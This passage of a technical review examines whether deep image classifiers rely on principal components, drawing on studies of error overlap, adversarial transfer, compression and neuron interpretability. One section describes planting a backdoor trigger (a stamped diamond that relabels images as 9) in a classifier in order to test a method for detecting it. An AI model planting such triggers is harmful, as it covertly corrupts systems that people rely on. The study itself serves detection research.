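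On the line drawings and the mixed pictures, the errors of people and networks overlapped little more than chance would predict. The networks' errors overlapped strongly with each other's, even when their designs differed. The highest κ, 0.793, was between two networks with 18 and 121 layers. CORnet-S, a network designed to imitate the primate visual system, had a κ of 0.711 with the standard ResNet-50 but only 0.066 with people on the mixed pictures. The average κ between two people was 0.331. When Klein and colleagues later recalculated such results with confidence intervals, the gap between people and networks remained, but many reported differences between networks were too small to distinguish from noise.

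A high κ would not prove that two classifiers work in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to the sorting algorithms Quicksort and Mergesort, which always produce the same sorted list by different steps. They regard similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a similar strategy.

### How much of the performance a simpler classifier accounts for

Nakkiran and colleagues tried to measure what share of a network's performance a simpler classifier explains. They used mutual information, written I(F; Y), the number of bits that the network's answer F provides about the true label Y. With two equally common classes, a perfect classifier provides 1 bit and a coin toss provides none.

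If L is the answer of the simpler classifier, I(F; Y | L) is the information that F adds for someone who already knows L. The part of the network's performance that the simpler classifier accounts for is then

μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

If F adds no information about Y beyond what L provides, μ equals I(F; Y), and the simpler classifier L accounts for all of F's information about Y. Suppose both classifiers are 90% accurate on two equally common classes, with errors spread evenly over the classes.

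| Errors of the two classifiers | μ as a share of I(F; Y) |
|---|---|
| All on the same images | 100% |
| Independent | 60% |
| All on different images | 49% |

Even independent errors give 60%, because two accurate classifiers both carry information about the true label. This makes μ hard to interpret by itself, so Nakkiran and colleagues compared the simpler classifier with an artificial one that was equally accurate but made its errors at random.

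Researchers trained a convolutional network to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. The best linear classifier gets about 87% of these right. When the network first reached that accuracy, the linear classifier accounted for 79% of its performance and a random classifier for 52%. On two similar tasks with CIFAR-10 photographs, the linear classifier accounted for 74% to 80% and the random one for at most 31%. The network had therefore learned something close to a linear classifier, which equal accuracy alone would not have shown.

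After that point the network's performance kept rising, but the amount the linear classifier accounted for levelled off. It stayed level even when training continued until the network fitted every training image. The network seems to have kept what the linear classifier could do and added to it.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested more complex explanations on one of the photograph tasks. They trained small convolutional networks on the answers of an 18-layer network that was more than 90% accurate. At the point in training when the 18-layer network performed as well as a six-layer one, the six-layer network accounted for 72% of the larger network's performance, compared with 40% for a random classifier of the same accuracy.

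These experiments support the general idea behind Shen's argument, that a simple model can account for much of what a network does. But the evidence is strongest for early training, and the simple models were linear classifiers and small convolutional networks. Comparing a class-subspace model's accuracy with a network's doesn't show how much of the network's behavior the subspace model accounts for.

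### Do networks use the same information as PCA?

Class subspaces depend only on each class's mean and covariance, so they contain no information about how three or more pixels vary together beyond what the pairs imply. Researchers can therefore test whether a network relies on the same information by creating images in which only the means and covariances are realistic.

For each CIFAR-10 class, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022, *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*) drew random images from a bell-curve distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real photographs in that class. These images look like coloured blurs to a person. The researchers trained one ResNet-18 on the artificial images and an identical one on the real photographs, then tested both on real photographs.

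The two networks were equally accurate for about the first 50 training steps, after which the network trained on real photographs became more accurate. Training lasted roughly 78,000 steps, so means and covariances adequately described what the network learned for less than a thousandth of the run. Networks trained on more realistic artificial images, from two kinds of image generator, matched the accuracy of the network trained on photographs for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

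In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) trained networks on real images and tested them on artificial ones at intervals during training. They also altered real images so that the mean and covariance of one class matched those of another, for instance giving aeroplanes the statistics of birds. After about 1,000 steps, one type of network assigned over 40% of the altered CIFAR-10 images to the new class, compared with 10% for guessing. Later in training, the networks became much less sensitive to means and covariances, and their accuracy on such images often fell below 10%.

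On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, however, this sensitivity hardly faded. Belrose and colleagues think this is because means and covariances are enough to produce realistic images in these datasets. Their artificial digits are easy to recognise, while their artificial CIFAR-10 pictures look nothing like aeroplanes or birds.

This is the best evidence for Shen's view of MNIST, because it comes from the behaviour of trained networks. But a network that recognises an artificial digit because it looks like a digit may still be using strokes and loops that class subspaces don't represent. The experiments also don't show that a network computes anything like the distance to a subspace. For photographs, the results are evidence against the inference, since a fully trained network depends mostly on patterns that means and covariances leave out.

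### Images made to fool one of the models

Another test is to alter images until one model misclassifies them, then give the same images to the other. If both models rely on the same features, the altered images should often cause errors in both. Kuo and colleagues ran this test on LeNet-5 and the version whose filters come from the Saab transform.

The table gives the accuracy on MNIST digits altered by three kinds of attack. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the same small amount, each in the direction that increases the model's loss. The basic iterative method repeats this in smaller steps. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that pushes an image across the boundary between two classes.

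| Attack | Model attacked | Accuracy of trained network | Accuracy of PCA-based network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | Trained | 2% | 96% |
| DeepFool | PCA-based | 97% | 2% |
| Fast gradient sign | Trained | 6% | 56% |
| Fast gradient sign | PCA-based | 34% | 4% |
| Basic iterative | Trained | 1% | 46% |
| Basic iterative | PCA-based | 57% | 1% |

Digit images altered with DeepFool to fool the trained network sharply reduced its accuracy but hardly affected the PCA-based model, which scores 97.2% on unaltered digits. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool cut the trained network's accuracy to 15%, while the PCA-based model's fell only from 62% to 59%. The two models' accuracies differ by a few points on ordinary test images, but their boundaries between classes are clearly in different places.

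Models with different decision boundaries can still work by the same mechanism. DeepFool moves an image only just across one model's boundary, so a second model can still classify the image correctly if its boundary lies slightly further away. Kuo and colleagues also built three PCA-based versions with the same convolutional filters. Two differed only in the starting points for the clustering that sets up the fully connected layers, and the third also used different numbers of clusters. DeepFool images made against one version cut its accuracy on MNIST to 2% but left the others at 78% to 81%. Models built on the same principle can therefore withstand most attacks made against each other.

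The PCA-based versions still shared more weaknesses with each other than with the trained network. An attack on one version lowered the others' accuracy to about 80%, while an attack on the trained network left the PCA-based design at 96%. This suggests a real difference between the designs, but Kuo and colleagues did not try the attack between two networks trained by backpropagation from different random starting weights. If an attack on one of those networks also barely affected the other, the 96% would be little evidence that PCA made the difference.

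The other two attacks transferred much better in both directions, but they also changed the images far more visibly. The better transfer could come from shared features, but heavy distortion can also make a digit harder for any model to classify. Separating the two effects would require a test with random noise of the same strength.

### Many models with the same accuracy

Many different models can usually fit the same training data and reach the same target accuracy, which machine-learning researchers call underspecification. Two models can score equally well on the test images and still behave differently on unusual ones, such as digits with a coloured background or a scratch across them.

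The four systems that Keysers compared on MNIST each made at least 42 errors but had only eight in common. Equally accurate models don't always differ this much, since the convolutional networks in Geirhos and colleagues' experiments had strongly overlapping errors. We therefore can't tell from accuracy alone whether two models make similar errors.

Fidelity and error consistency have a related weakness, because both depend on the images that researchers choose for the test. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, compare networks through their weights instead. Comparing the weights one by one would not work, since networks with different weights can compute the same thing. For example, one network might multiply two pixels directly and get x₁x₂. Another might compute

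¼[(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²]

which uses different weighted sums but always gives the same answer.

Their solution works for networks that multiply weighted sums together instead of using functions such as the ReLU. The output of such a network is a polynomial in the pixel values, and its coefficients form a table of numbers called a tensor. After a step that makes the order of the pixels in each product irrelevant, both networks in the example have the same tensor. Tensor similarity is then

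sim(A, B) = E[A(x)·B(x)] / √(E[‖A(x)‖²] E[‖B(x)‖²])

where A(x) and B(x) are the outputs of the two networks and E is the average over all possible inputs x made of bell-curve noise. The method calculates these averages exactly from the weights, without generating any inputs. The result is 1 only if the two networks give the same outputs for every input, apart from a constant positive factor.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the measure by planting a hidden flaw, or backdoor, in a network. They trained the network on photographs of house numbers, then stamped a small black diamond on 10% of the images, changed the labels of those images to 9, and continued training. The network then classified 96% of the images with a diamond as 9, while its accuracy on ordinary test images remained at 81%.

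They then measured how sharply each method separated the versions of the network saved before the change from those saved after it. The score is the average similarity within the two groups minus the average similarity between them.

| Method | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Direct comparison of weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the output "9" only | 0.43 |
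| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The outputs on images with the diamond gave the clearest separation, but only someone who already knew about the diamond could run that test. Among the tests that don't require this knowledge, tensor similarity did best. The experiment also shows that similar accuracy doesn't imply the same mechanisms, since two versions of one network performed about equally well on ordinary images even though one contained a mechanism that the other lacked.

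Averaging over noise has a drawback for comparisons with PCA. The corners of an MNIST image are almost always black, so the weights attached to them make no difference to how a model responds to real digits, but they do affect its response to noise. Two models could therefore give the same response to every real digit and still get a low similarity. A similarity of 1 shows that two networks compute the same function, but they may use different intermediate steps, as Quicksort and Mergesort do to sort a list.

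The restriction to polynomials also excludes most networks in use, including the LeNet-5 that Kuo and colleagues trained. It allows the basic class-subspace classifier, whose scores are sums of squares and therefore polynomials. It excludes the versions with rotations and error groups because they take the highest of several scores. Researchers could train a polynomial network on MNIST by gradient descent and compare its weights directly with those that PCA produces.

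## Do trained deep networks themselves work in principal subspaces?

Each layer of a deep network turns an image into a list of activations, and PCA works on these lists just as it does on lists of pixels. In trained image networks, the activations often vary mainly along a few dozen directions or fewer, even in layers with hundreds of neurons. These directions are principal components of the activations, whereas Shen's classifier and eigenfaces use principal components of the pixels.

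Pixel components depend only on the images, while activation components also depend on the network's weights, which gradient descent has adjusted using labels. Suppose class A contains the two-pixel images (6, 6) and (4, 4), and class B contains (6, 4) and (4, 6). The pixels have the same variance in every direction, and no single direction separates the classes. Now suppose the network has a layer of two neurons that compute |x₁ + x₂ − 10| and |x₁ − x₂|.

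| Image | Class | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 6) | A | 2 | 0 |
| (4, 4) | A | 2 | 0 |
| (6, 4) | B | 0 | 2 |
| (4, 6) | B | 0 | 2 |

The first component of the activations, (0.71, −0.71), explains all their variance and separates the classes perfectly. PCA succeeds here only because the neurons have already separated the classes.

Activation components are also harder to picture. Each has one weight per neuron instead of one per pixel. Because the layers are nonlinear, there is usually no fixed pattern that, when added to any image, would move its activations along that component.

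### A few components in the later layers

In *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023) examined a ResNet-18 with 92.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They recorded its activations at nine points, after the first pooling layer and after each of the eight convolutional blocks that follow. At each point they rescaled every activation to the same variance, ran PCA on the activations from the training images and kept the first d components. They then trained three simple classifiers on these components and tested them on new images. One took a vote among the ten nearest training images, one chose the class with the nearest average, and one was a linear support vector machine.

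From the fifth block on, all three classifiers matched the network's own accuracy with ten components or fewer, and adding more made no difference. After the sixth block, two or three components were enough for 90% of that accuracy, or about 83% of test images correctly classified. In the second half of the network, the components needed to reach 90% of the network's accuracy accounted for only 20% to 40% of the variance.

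A rule such as Shen's, which keeps 80% of the variance, would therefore retain far more than these classifiers need. But the other 60% to 80% of the variance is not necessarily noise. Late in training, as each class shrinks towards a single point, the ten points tend to spread out evenly, a pattern known as neural collapse. Ten evenly spread points differ along nine directions, each with one-ninth of the variance, so two or three components would hold 22% to 33%, close to the measured range. Ten tight clusters can usually be told apart in two dimensions, so the remaining components may mostly separate classes that the first few already separate.

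In the first four blocks, by contrast, the nearest-neighbour classifier did best with about 100 components and got worse with more, and the class-average classifier levelled off at about the same number. The support vector machine kept improving as Harley and colleagues added components, so the low-variance components must contain information about the classes. Later blocks presumably turn some of this information into larger differences.

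All three classifiers learn from labels, so their accuracy shows what information the activations contain, but not which part of it the rest of the network uses.

### When a large variance misleads

Knowing in advance what a network has to compute makes it easier to find out how variance relates to importance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small four-layer networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. Each network had an easy task, to output the value of a single input, and a hard one, to output whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The trained networks did both perfectly on new lists.

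In the last layer before the output, the easy answer nevertheless accounted for much more of the variance than the hard one. A plot of the first two components showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy answer, and almost no trace of the hard answer. The hard answer was present in later components, but someone who saw only the plot might conclude that the network had learned only the easy one.

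Part of the reason is the order of learning. The networks learned the easy answer almost at once, and its share of the variance kept growing while they learned the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard answer first, the gap narrowed, but the easy answer still had the larger share. They found similar biases in ResNets and transformers, though some combinations of design, task and training method weakened or reversed them.

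Image classifiers output only one label per image, so their leading components may be a better guide to the features they use. But a network that recognises a bus partly by its colour and partly by the arrangement of its windows could represent the colour in its first component and the window arrangement in its fortieth, so the leading components would miss a feature it uses.

### Principal Component Networks

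If a layer's activations stay close to a low-dimensional subspace, most of the weights applied to them are unnecessary. *Principal Component Networks* (Waleffe and Rekatsinas, 2020) uses this redundancy to shrink networks during training. The method trains a wide network for a few passes through the data (epochs), runs PCA on the activations entering each layer, rewrites the layer in terms of the leading components, and then continues training the smaller network.

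Let h be the list of activations entering a layer, μ its average, W the weights and b the constants. The layer computes σ(hW + b), where σ is the neurons' fixed function. If the columns of V are all the principal components, then

hW + b = (h − μ)V · VᵀW + (b + μW)

Multiplying a list by V and then by Vᵀ leaves it unchanged, so nothing has changed so far. Keeping only the first k columns of V, called U, makes the weight matrix smaller. The new matrix, UᵀW, has k rows, one for each component kept. Gradient descent still adjusts this matrix and the constants, but U stays fixed.

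In one wide ResNet, the last block received 256 activations at each position, and at most 42 directions had a variance above the chosen threshold. For an ordinary layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, keeping 42 components would cut the trainable weights from 65,536 to 10,752, though the program must also store the 10,752 fixed numbers in U. Similarly, a small MNIST network had 450 neurons in its hidden layer and 98% accuracy, but its activations occupied only a little over 40 dimensions.

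| Network | Dataset | Trainable weights before | Trainable weights after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv4 | CIFAR-10 | 2.43 million | 0.10 million | 75.16% | 77.25% |
| WideResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 4.33 million | 1.32 million | 93.60% | 93.52% |
| VGG-19 | ImageNet | 143.7 million | 27.2 million | 70.99% | 70.27% |
| WideResNet-50 | ImageNet | 98.0 million | 62.4 million | 77.52% | 77.64% |

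The differences for the two wide ResNets are tiny. On CIFAR-10, the results of repeated runs with the full and reduced networks overlapped. Conv4, a small convolutional network, improved because it had been overfitting (learning peculiarities of the training images). One layer held 86% of Conv4's weights, and when Waleffe and Rekatsinas left that layer at full size, the improvement vanished. Stronger compression reduces accuracy. With 0.47 million trainable weights, WideResNet-20 fell to 92.50%, still above the 91.03% of an ordinary ResNet-20 with 0.27 million.

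The program found these subspaces early, after 15 of 182 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 16 of 90 on ImageNet. The network could then learn nearly everything it needed within them. PCA determined only the subspaces, and the network still had to learn its weights within them by gradient descent.

In a revised version of the paper, Waleffe and Rekatsinas (2022) also compared their method with EB Train, which shrinks a network by deleting whole filters. With 30% fewer trainable weights, a ResNet-50 on ImageNet lost 0.45 percentage points of accuracy under their method and 1.73 under EB Train. With 50% fewer, the losses were 1.61 and 2.24 points. Cutting components may work better because an important direction can be spread over many filters that each look unimportant alone.

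These results seem to conflict with the finding that low-variance components helped the support vector machine in early layers. But Principal Component Networks keep dozens of components per layer and continue training after the rest are removed, so the remaining weights can make up for some of what was lost.

### The rainbow model

Principal Component Networks simplify the weights of a trained network. Guth, Ménard, Mallat and colleagues went further in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023), replacing the weights with random numbers and keeping only a statistical description of the originals. They started from the familiar puzzle that training the same network twice from different random starting weights gives two networks that are about equally accurate, even though their weights look unrelated.

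Their answer, the rainbow model, treats the incoming weights of each neuron as a random draw. All the neurons in a layer share one distribution, and in the simplest version this is a bell curve with mean zero and covariance C. The weights of a layer then have the form

W = G C^½

where G contains independent random numbers and C^½ stretches them along some directions and shrinks them along others. On this account, training has to find C, and the particular numbers in G hardly matter if the layer is wide enough.

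A complication is that neuron 17 in one network does a different job from neuron 17 in another, so the weights of the next layer cannot simply be carried over. Guth and colleagues found that the activations of two wide networks nearly match after a rotation, a change of axes that leaves all distances as they were. They therefore built new networks one layer at a time:

1. Draw random weights for the first layer, using the covariance estimated from the trained network.
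2. Run the training images through this layer and find the rotation that brings its activations closest to those of the trained network.
3. Rotate the next layer's covariance in the same way, draw that layer's weights, and repeat.

A test of this on CIFAR-10 used a seven-layer version of the scattering network, with fixed wavelets and learned matrices. The trained network was 92% accurate. At the largest width tested, a network with newly drawn weights reached 85% with the original final classifier, rotated to fit, and 89% with a retrained classifier.

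The new network therefore keeps most of the accuracy, but the error rate rises from 8% to 15%, or to 11% with retraining. The 85% accuracy without retraining is better evidence for the model than the 89% with it, because a method with no learned features, equivalent to an infinitely wide untrained network, has reached 90%. The original classifier, by contrast, can work on the new network only if the new activations carry much the same information in the same arrangement, up to a rotation.

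#### Which directions matter

The principal components of the covariance C are the directions along which the weights of a layer's neurons vary most. In a smaller scattering network with 128 neurons per layer, about 30 of these directions accounted for nearly all the accuracy. The rest seemed to be left over from the random starting weights, and removing them did not hurt accuracy.

Finding these directions normally requires a trained layer. Guth and colleagues asked whether PCA on the activations entering the layer would find them too. They projected the layer's weights onto the first r principal components of the activations. For comparison, they also projected the weights onto their own first r components and onto r random directions. The activation components did nearly as well as the weight components, which are the best choice for capturing the weights' variance. The match was closer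 in early layers than in deep ones, where the labels matter more.

This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing that a deep network works with principal components. Layers tend to use the directions in which their inputs vary most. The PCA step itself uses no labels, but the activations it analyzes come from earlier layers that gradient descent has already trained with labels. The subspace also doesn't determine how strongly the layer should weight each direction within it.

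Guth and colleagues also followed the weights of the same networks during training, and their results suggest how the pattern arises. Gradient descent mainly stretched the weights along the leading directions, beginning with the first, while the neurons hardly moved relative to one another. Undoing the stretch at the end of training nearly recovered the initial random weights, which helps explain why fresh random numbers can replace them.

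#### Conditions

The bell-curve version depends on the fixed wavelets. Ordinary convolutional networks learn their spatial filters, many of which respond to edges at a particular angle and scale, and no single bell curve produces such a collection. The layers must also be wide, because in narrower networks the weights depart from a bell curve and the newly drawn networks do worse. On ImageNet, the approximation was inadequate at the widths used in practice. Where it holds, the covariance of a whole layer matters more than the weights of any one neuron, so interpreting neurons one at a time may be misleading.

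Some of the underlying observations also hold for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. Activations from different runs became more alike as the network grew wider, except in the last few layers, and the weights concentrated on relatively few directions, roughly 10 in early layers and 60 in late ones.

In *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, Guth and Ménard (2024) ran PCA on the learned spatial filters in each layer of VGG networks, an older convolutional design. They found nearly the same few smooth patterns in every layer after the first, for several filter sizes and for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The patterns appeared even when they trained a network on random labels. When they fixed a network's filters to these patterns and trained it only to combine the resulting maps, it recovered most of the accuracy.

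Labels therefore seem to matter little for the spatial filters and much more for how the maps are combined. This fits the finding that scattering networks improved greatly on ImageNet when they learned these combinations. The main directions for combining maps were also similar across datasets over a range of layers, but Guth and Ménard note that these directions are hard to visualise or interpret.

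### Means and covariances first

Principal components of the pixels play a part in deep networks, mostly early in training. Refinetti and colleagues, and also Belrose and colleagues, found that networks rely on means and covariances at that stage. The mathematics of a single neuron may explain why.

Suppose a neuron has to separate two classes and computes σ(w · x), with weights w close to zero. Refinetti and colleagues expanded the gradient in powers of w. The first term contains only the average images of the two classes, so the weights start to move in the direction

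m = μ₊ − μ₋

The next term contains products of two pixels. It turns the weights towards S⁻¹m, where S is the covariance within the classes, which is the direction linear discriminant analysis would choose. In the example, the next useful correction came from products of four pixels. The statistics that determined the angle of the boundary between the classes became more complex, but the neuron's calculation did not, because the boundary remained a straight line throughout.

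This derivation doesn't carry over directly to deep networks, but the same order appeared in LeNet, two deep convolutional networks, a two-layer network and a vision transformer. It also appeared in a ResNet-18 that had already learned ImageNet, so small random starting weights cannot be the whole explanation. Belrose and colleagues separated the first two stages. Accuracy on artificial images with realistic brightness in each pixel but no links between pixels peaked earlier and lower than accuracy on images that also had realistic covariances. Early in training, some networks classified the images without links between pixels better than real photographs.

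The effect does not require labels. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) examines networks that learn to remove noise from pictures, the method behind many image generators. It reports that, for about the first 1,000 training steps, one such network did equally well on CIFAR-10 photographs and on coloured blurs with the same mean and covariance. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats the general pattern as established and extends it to language models, which first learn how often words and short sequences occur.

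It is less certain why networks learn means and covariances early. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying networks during training, raises the possibility that networks learn frequent patterns first. These statistics would then come early because the world, or the way people collect data, makes such patterns common.

#### How principal components help and then drop out

The latest work, *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026), connects this order of learning to PCA more closely. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). When a pattern is equally likely to appear anywhere in an image, PCA finds these waves, and their amplitudes determine all the variances. The phases, which line the waves up into edges, then have no effect on PCA's result. In the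 paper, combining the amplitudes of a snake photograph with the phases of a bird photograph produced an image that looked like a noisy bird.

A two-layer network was trained to distinguish close-up photographs of cotton from photographs of lace, and tested on ordinary images and on images whose phases came from the other class. At first it did equally well on both, so it was using only the amplitudes. Later it did worse on the mixed images than on the ordinary ones, as it began to use the phases too.

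Phases are hard to learn alone. Ricci and colleagues proved that if all the waves are equally strong, the number of examples a single neuron needs grows roughly with the cube of the number of pixels. Photographs are easier because a few broad waves are much stronger than the rest. The researchers also gave both classes of texture the same amplitudes, so that only the phases differed. The network learned much faster when these amplitudes were natural than when all the waves were equally strong, and so did a ResNet-18 trained on ten groups of ImageNet classes. Strong components can thus speed up learning even when they contain no information about the class.

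A simulation with 300 pixels shows how this could work. The neuron's weights first lined up with all the leading components, including useless ones. They then lost the useless ones and kept the two directions in which the phases differed between the classes. The speed-up has less theoretical support than the difficulty result because Ricci and colleagues state it as a conjecture. It also requires the useful directions to be among the leading components. When it holds, the principal components of the pixels guide the weights early in training, but by the end the weights no longer follow most of them.

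## Are principal components easier to understand than single neurons?

Shen displayed the weights of ten first-layer neurons from the trained MNIST network as small pictures, which look like static. The leading components for the digit 8 look like an average 8, a tilt and a shift, and Shen considers them much easier to decipher. They are easier to describe, but a description can be wrong. Experiments on deeper layers show that people often misjudge what a unit responds to, even when they have clear example pictures.

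### What a resemblance shows

Among all images of length 1, the one that produces the largest weighted sum is the list of weights itself. A picture of a first-layer neuron's weights therefore shows its ideal input. A component that looks like an average 8 gives its largest sum for an average 8. It also gives a large sum for many 3s, because their strokes cover some of the same pixels, but we can't tell how large from the picture alone.

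The components look like digits because they consist of digits. For uncentred PCA, rearranging the eigenvector equation gives

p = (1/(nλ)) Σ (xᵢᵀp) xᵢ

so every component is a weighted sum of the training images of its class. Plain gradient descent also adds weighted sums of training images to the weights of a fully connected first layer, but it adds them to random starting values. If a pixel near the corner is black in every training image, its weight never changes and stays random. Some of the static in Shen's pictures probably comes from such leftovers, which make little or no difference to how the neuron responds to real digits. A noisy picture doesn't prove that a neuron does nothing intelligible.

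Shen also draws an analogy to neuroscience, but calls it speculative. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual system that respond to edges at particular angles, which might mean that neurons take on patterns common in the world.

Resemblance is less helpful for later components. PCA keeps components at right angles even if the ways people's handwriting varies are not, and reversing all the signs of a component gives an equally valid one. When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a tiny change in the data can also rotate their components substantially. The table shows this for two-pixel images, with eigenvalues of 2.51 and 2.49 in every row.

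| Variance of pixel 1 | Variance of pixel 2 | Covariance | First component | Natural reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 2.50 | 0.01 | (0.71, 0.71) | Overall brightness |
| 2.50 | 2.50 | −0.01 | (0.71, −0.71) | Contrast |
| 2.51 | 2.49 | 0 | (1, 0) | Pixel 1 alone |

A few extra images could change one row into another. This is less likely for the leading components of a digit, because their eigenvalues tend to be further apart.

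In Shen's classifier, the score for a digit stays the same however we rotate the components within that digit's subspace. "Tilt" and "shift" are useful names for two axes, but the prediction depends only on the subspace that all the axes span together.

### How researchers explain a neuron

In deeper layers the weights apply to activations instead of pixels, so they don't form a picture. Researchers instead look for images that strongly activate a unit, either by picking photographs from a dataset or by synthesising an image from noise, changing the pixels step by step to raise the activation. In a convolutional layer, a unit usually means one filter at all its positions.

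*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) reports an experiment in which people judged whether synthetic images, generated to activate units in AlexNet, looked like familiar objects. They said yes 71.2% of the time for the output layer, where each neuron represents a class, but the hidden layers contained few interpretable units. Even a recognisable image didn't guarantee that a unit was selective for the object shown. People labelled the image for one hidden unit "dogs", and the photograph that activated the unit most showed a retriever, but "monitor" ranked highest on a measure based on the average activation for each class. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) reports another weakness of synthetic images: those for the last layer of one network took very different paths through most of the earlier layers than natural photographs did.

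Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the human judge with a set of photographs in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials and colours. Their program marks the regions where a unit's activation is in its top 0.5% and compares them with the outlines of each concept. The score is

IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in either region)

added up over the whole dataset. If a unit marks 80 pixels, the outlines of dogs cover 100 and 60 pixels are in both, the score is 60/120 = 0.5. The program calls the unit a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeds 0.04, a low bar. A unit that detects something missing from the list of concepts gets no credit.

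Bau and colleagues also used the score to test whether neurons are more meaningful than other directions. They took the 256 units of one layer in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes and rotated the axes at random, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The rotation preserved all the information in the layer, but the match with human concepts got worse as the rotation increased. One likely reason is that the ReLU acts on each neuron separately. The experiment shows that neurons are easier to name than random directions, but it didn't test principal components, which aren't random.

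A good name for a unit doesn't show whether the network depends on it. Researchers test this by removing the unit, for example by setting its activation to zero, and measuring how much accuracy drops. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues did this in 2018 and found that how selectively a unit responds to one class poorly predicts its importance. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, used work on single neurons as a case study of how reliance on intuition can mislead researchers. Oikarinen (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, treats what activates a neuron and how the neuron affects the output as separate problems that need different tests.

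### Neurons with several meanings

Some neurons, called polysemantic, respond to unrelated things, such as cats and buses. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. The directions can't all be at right angles, so features share neurons.

Suppose two neurons represent three equally common features, and each image contains exactly one feature. The neurons' activations can be negative.

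| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Bus | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| Flower | 0 | −1 |

Neuron 2 responds identically to cats and buses, so the images that activate it most would be a confusing mixture. PCA doesn't help, because both neurons have a variance of 0.5 and their covariance is zero. Every direction therefore has the same variance, and PCA can't single out the three meaningful ones. Even with unequal variances, it could return only two directions, at right angles to each other.

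If a feature is spread over many neurons, a single component can capture it in one number. This would fit the rainbow model, in which the covariance of a whole layer's weights matters more than any single neuron. Whether components or neurons are easier to understand therefore depends on how the network arranges its features, and only experiments can show that arrangement.

### Can people predict what a unit responds to?

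*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this, with more than 1,900 participants and 767 units from nine networks. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very little, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. When the examples were photographs, they were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Synthetic images helped less.

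The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from roughly 60% to 85%, but the more accurate ones were no easier to interpret. None was more interpretable than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

The 80% comes from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs were the most and least activating ones in ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two versions of ResNet-50 with slightly less extreme photographs, around the 99th percentile of activation. People did much worse, and with synthetic examples they were close to guessing. The test was fair because activations tapered off smoothly, with no sign of a separate group of images at the very top. People had learned what a unit's most activating images looked like but could infer little about its response to other images, and a picture of a component has the same limitation.

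Even the easy scores may be too high. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the ranking. These contain almost no information about the unit, so participants should have done no better than chance.

| Network | Participants in control | Original score | Control score | Difference |
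|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62 | 83% | 60.0% | 23 points |
| ViT-B/32 | 46 | 80% | 53.6% | 26 points |

People could still use the weakly activating examples to rule out one of the answers. This helped more with ResNet-50, so its gain over the control is smaller even though its raw score is higher. A pilot for *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) had a similar problem. Its 42 participants judged which of two partly covered photographs would activate a unit more, and the control group was already right in 83% of trials.

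Covering part of a photograph tests whether people know which part matters. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, 2021) reports a large online experiment of this kind, which found no evidence that synthetic images helped people more than simple alternatives such as strongly activating photographs.

Human tests are also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024) therefore introduces a program that does the task instead of people. Its scores correlate strongly with human scores, but the task's flaws presumably affect both.

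### Principal components of a layer

Nolan Dey and colleagues compared neurons with principal components directly. Their early paper, *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020), began with 28 artificial striped filters that differed only in the angle of the stripes, their spacing, and the position of light and dark. PCA on the filters' activations found spacing and position but missed angle. Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose values are statistically independent and doesn't require the directions to be at right angles, found all three.

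Dey and colleagues then collected activations from the first two layers of InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, for a million ImageNet photographs. From earlier studies of individual neurons, they expected seven kinds of variation, such as stripe angle and contrast between orange and blue. With 16 components, PCA found five of the seven in the first layer and six in the second, and ICA found all seven in both. The researchers themselves judged the pictures, and they warned that people tend to notice the changes they expect.

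The strongest evidence in favour of components comes from a later study of AlexNet, *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025). A relatively small number of components explained much of the variance in a layer's activations, and these components were significantly more interpretable than neurons. In most layers, deleting the highest-variance components one after another also reduced ImageNet accuracy more than deleting the highest-variance neurons in the same way.

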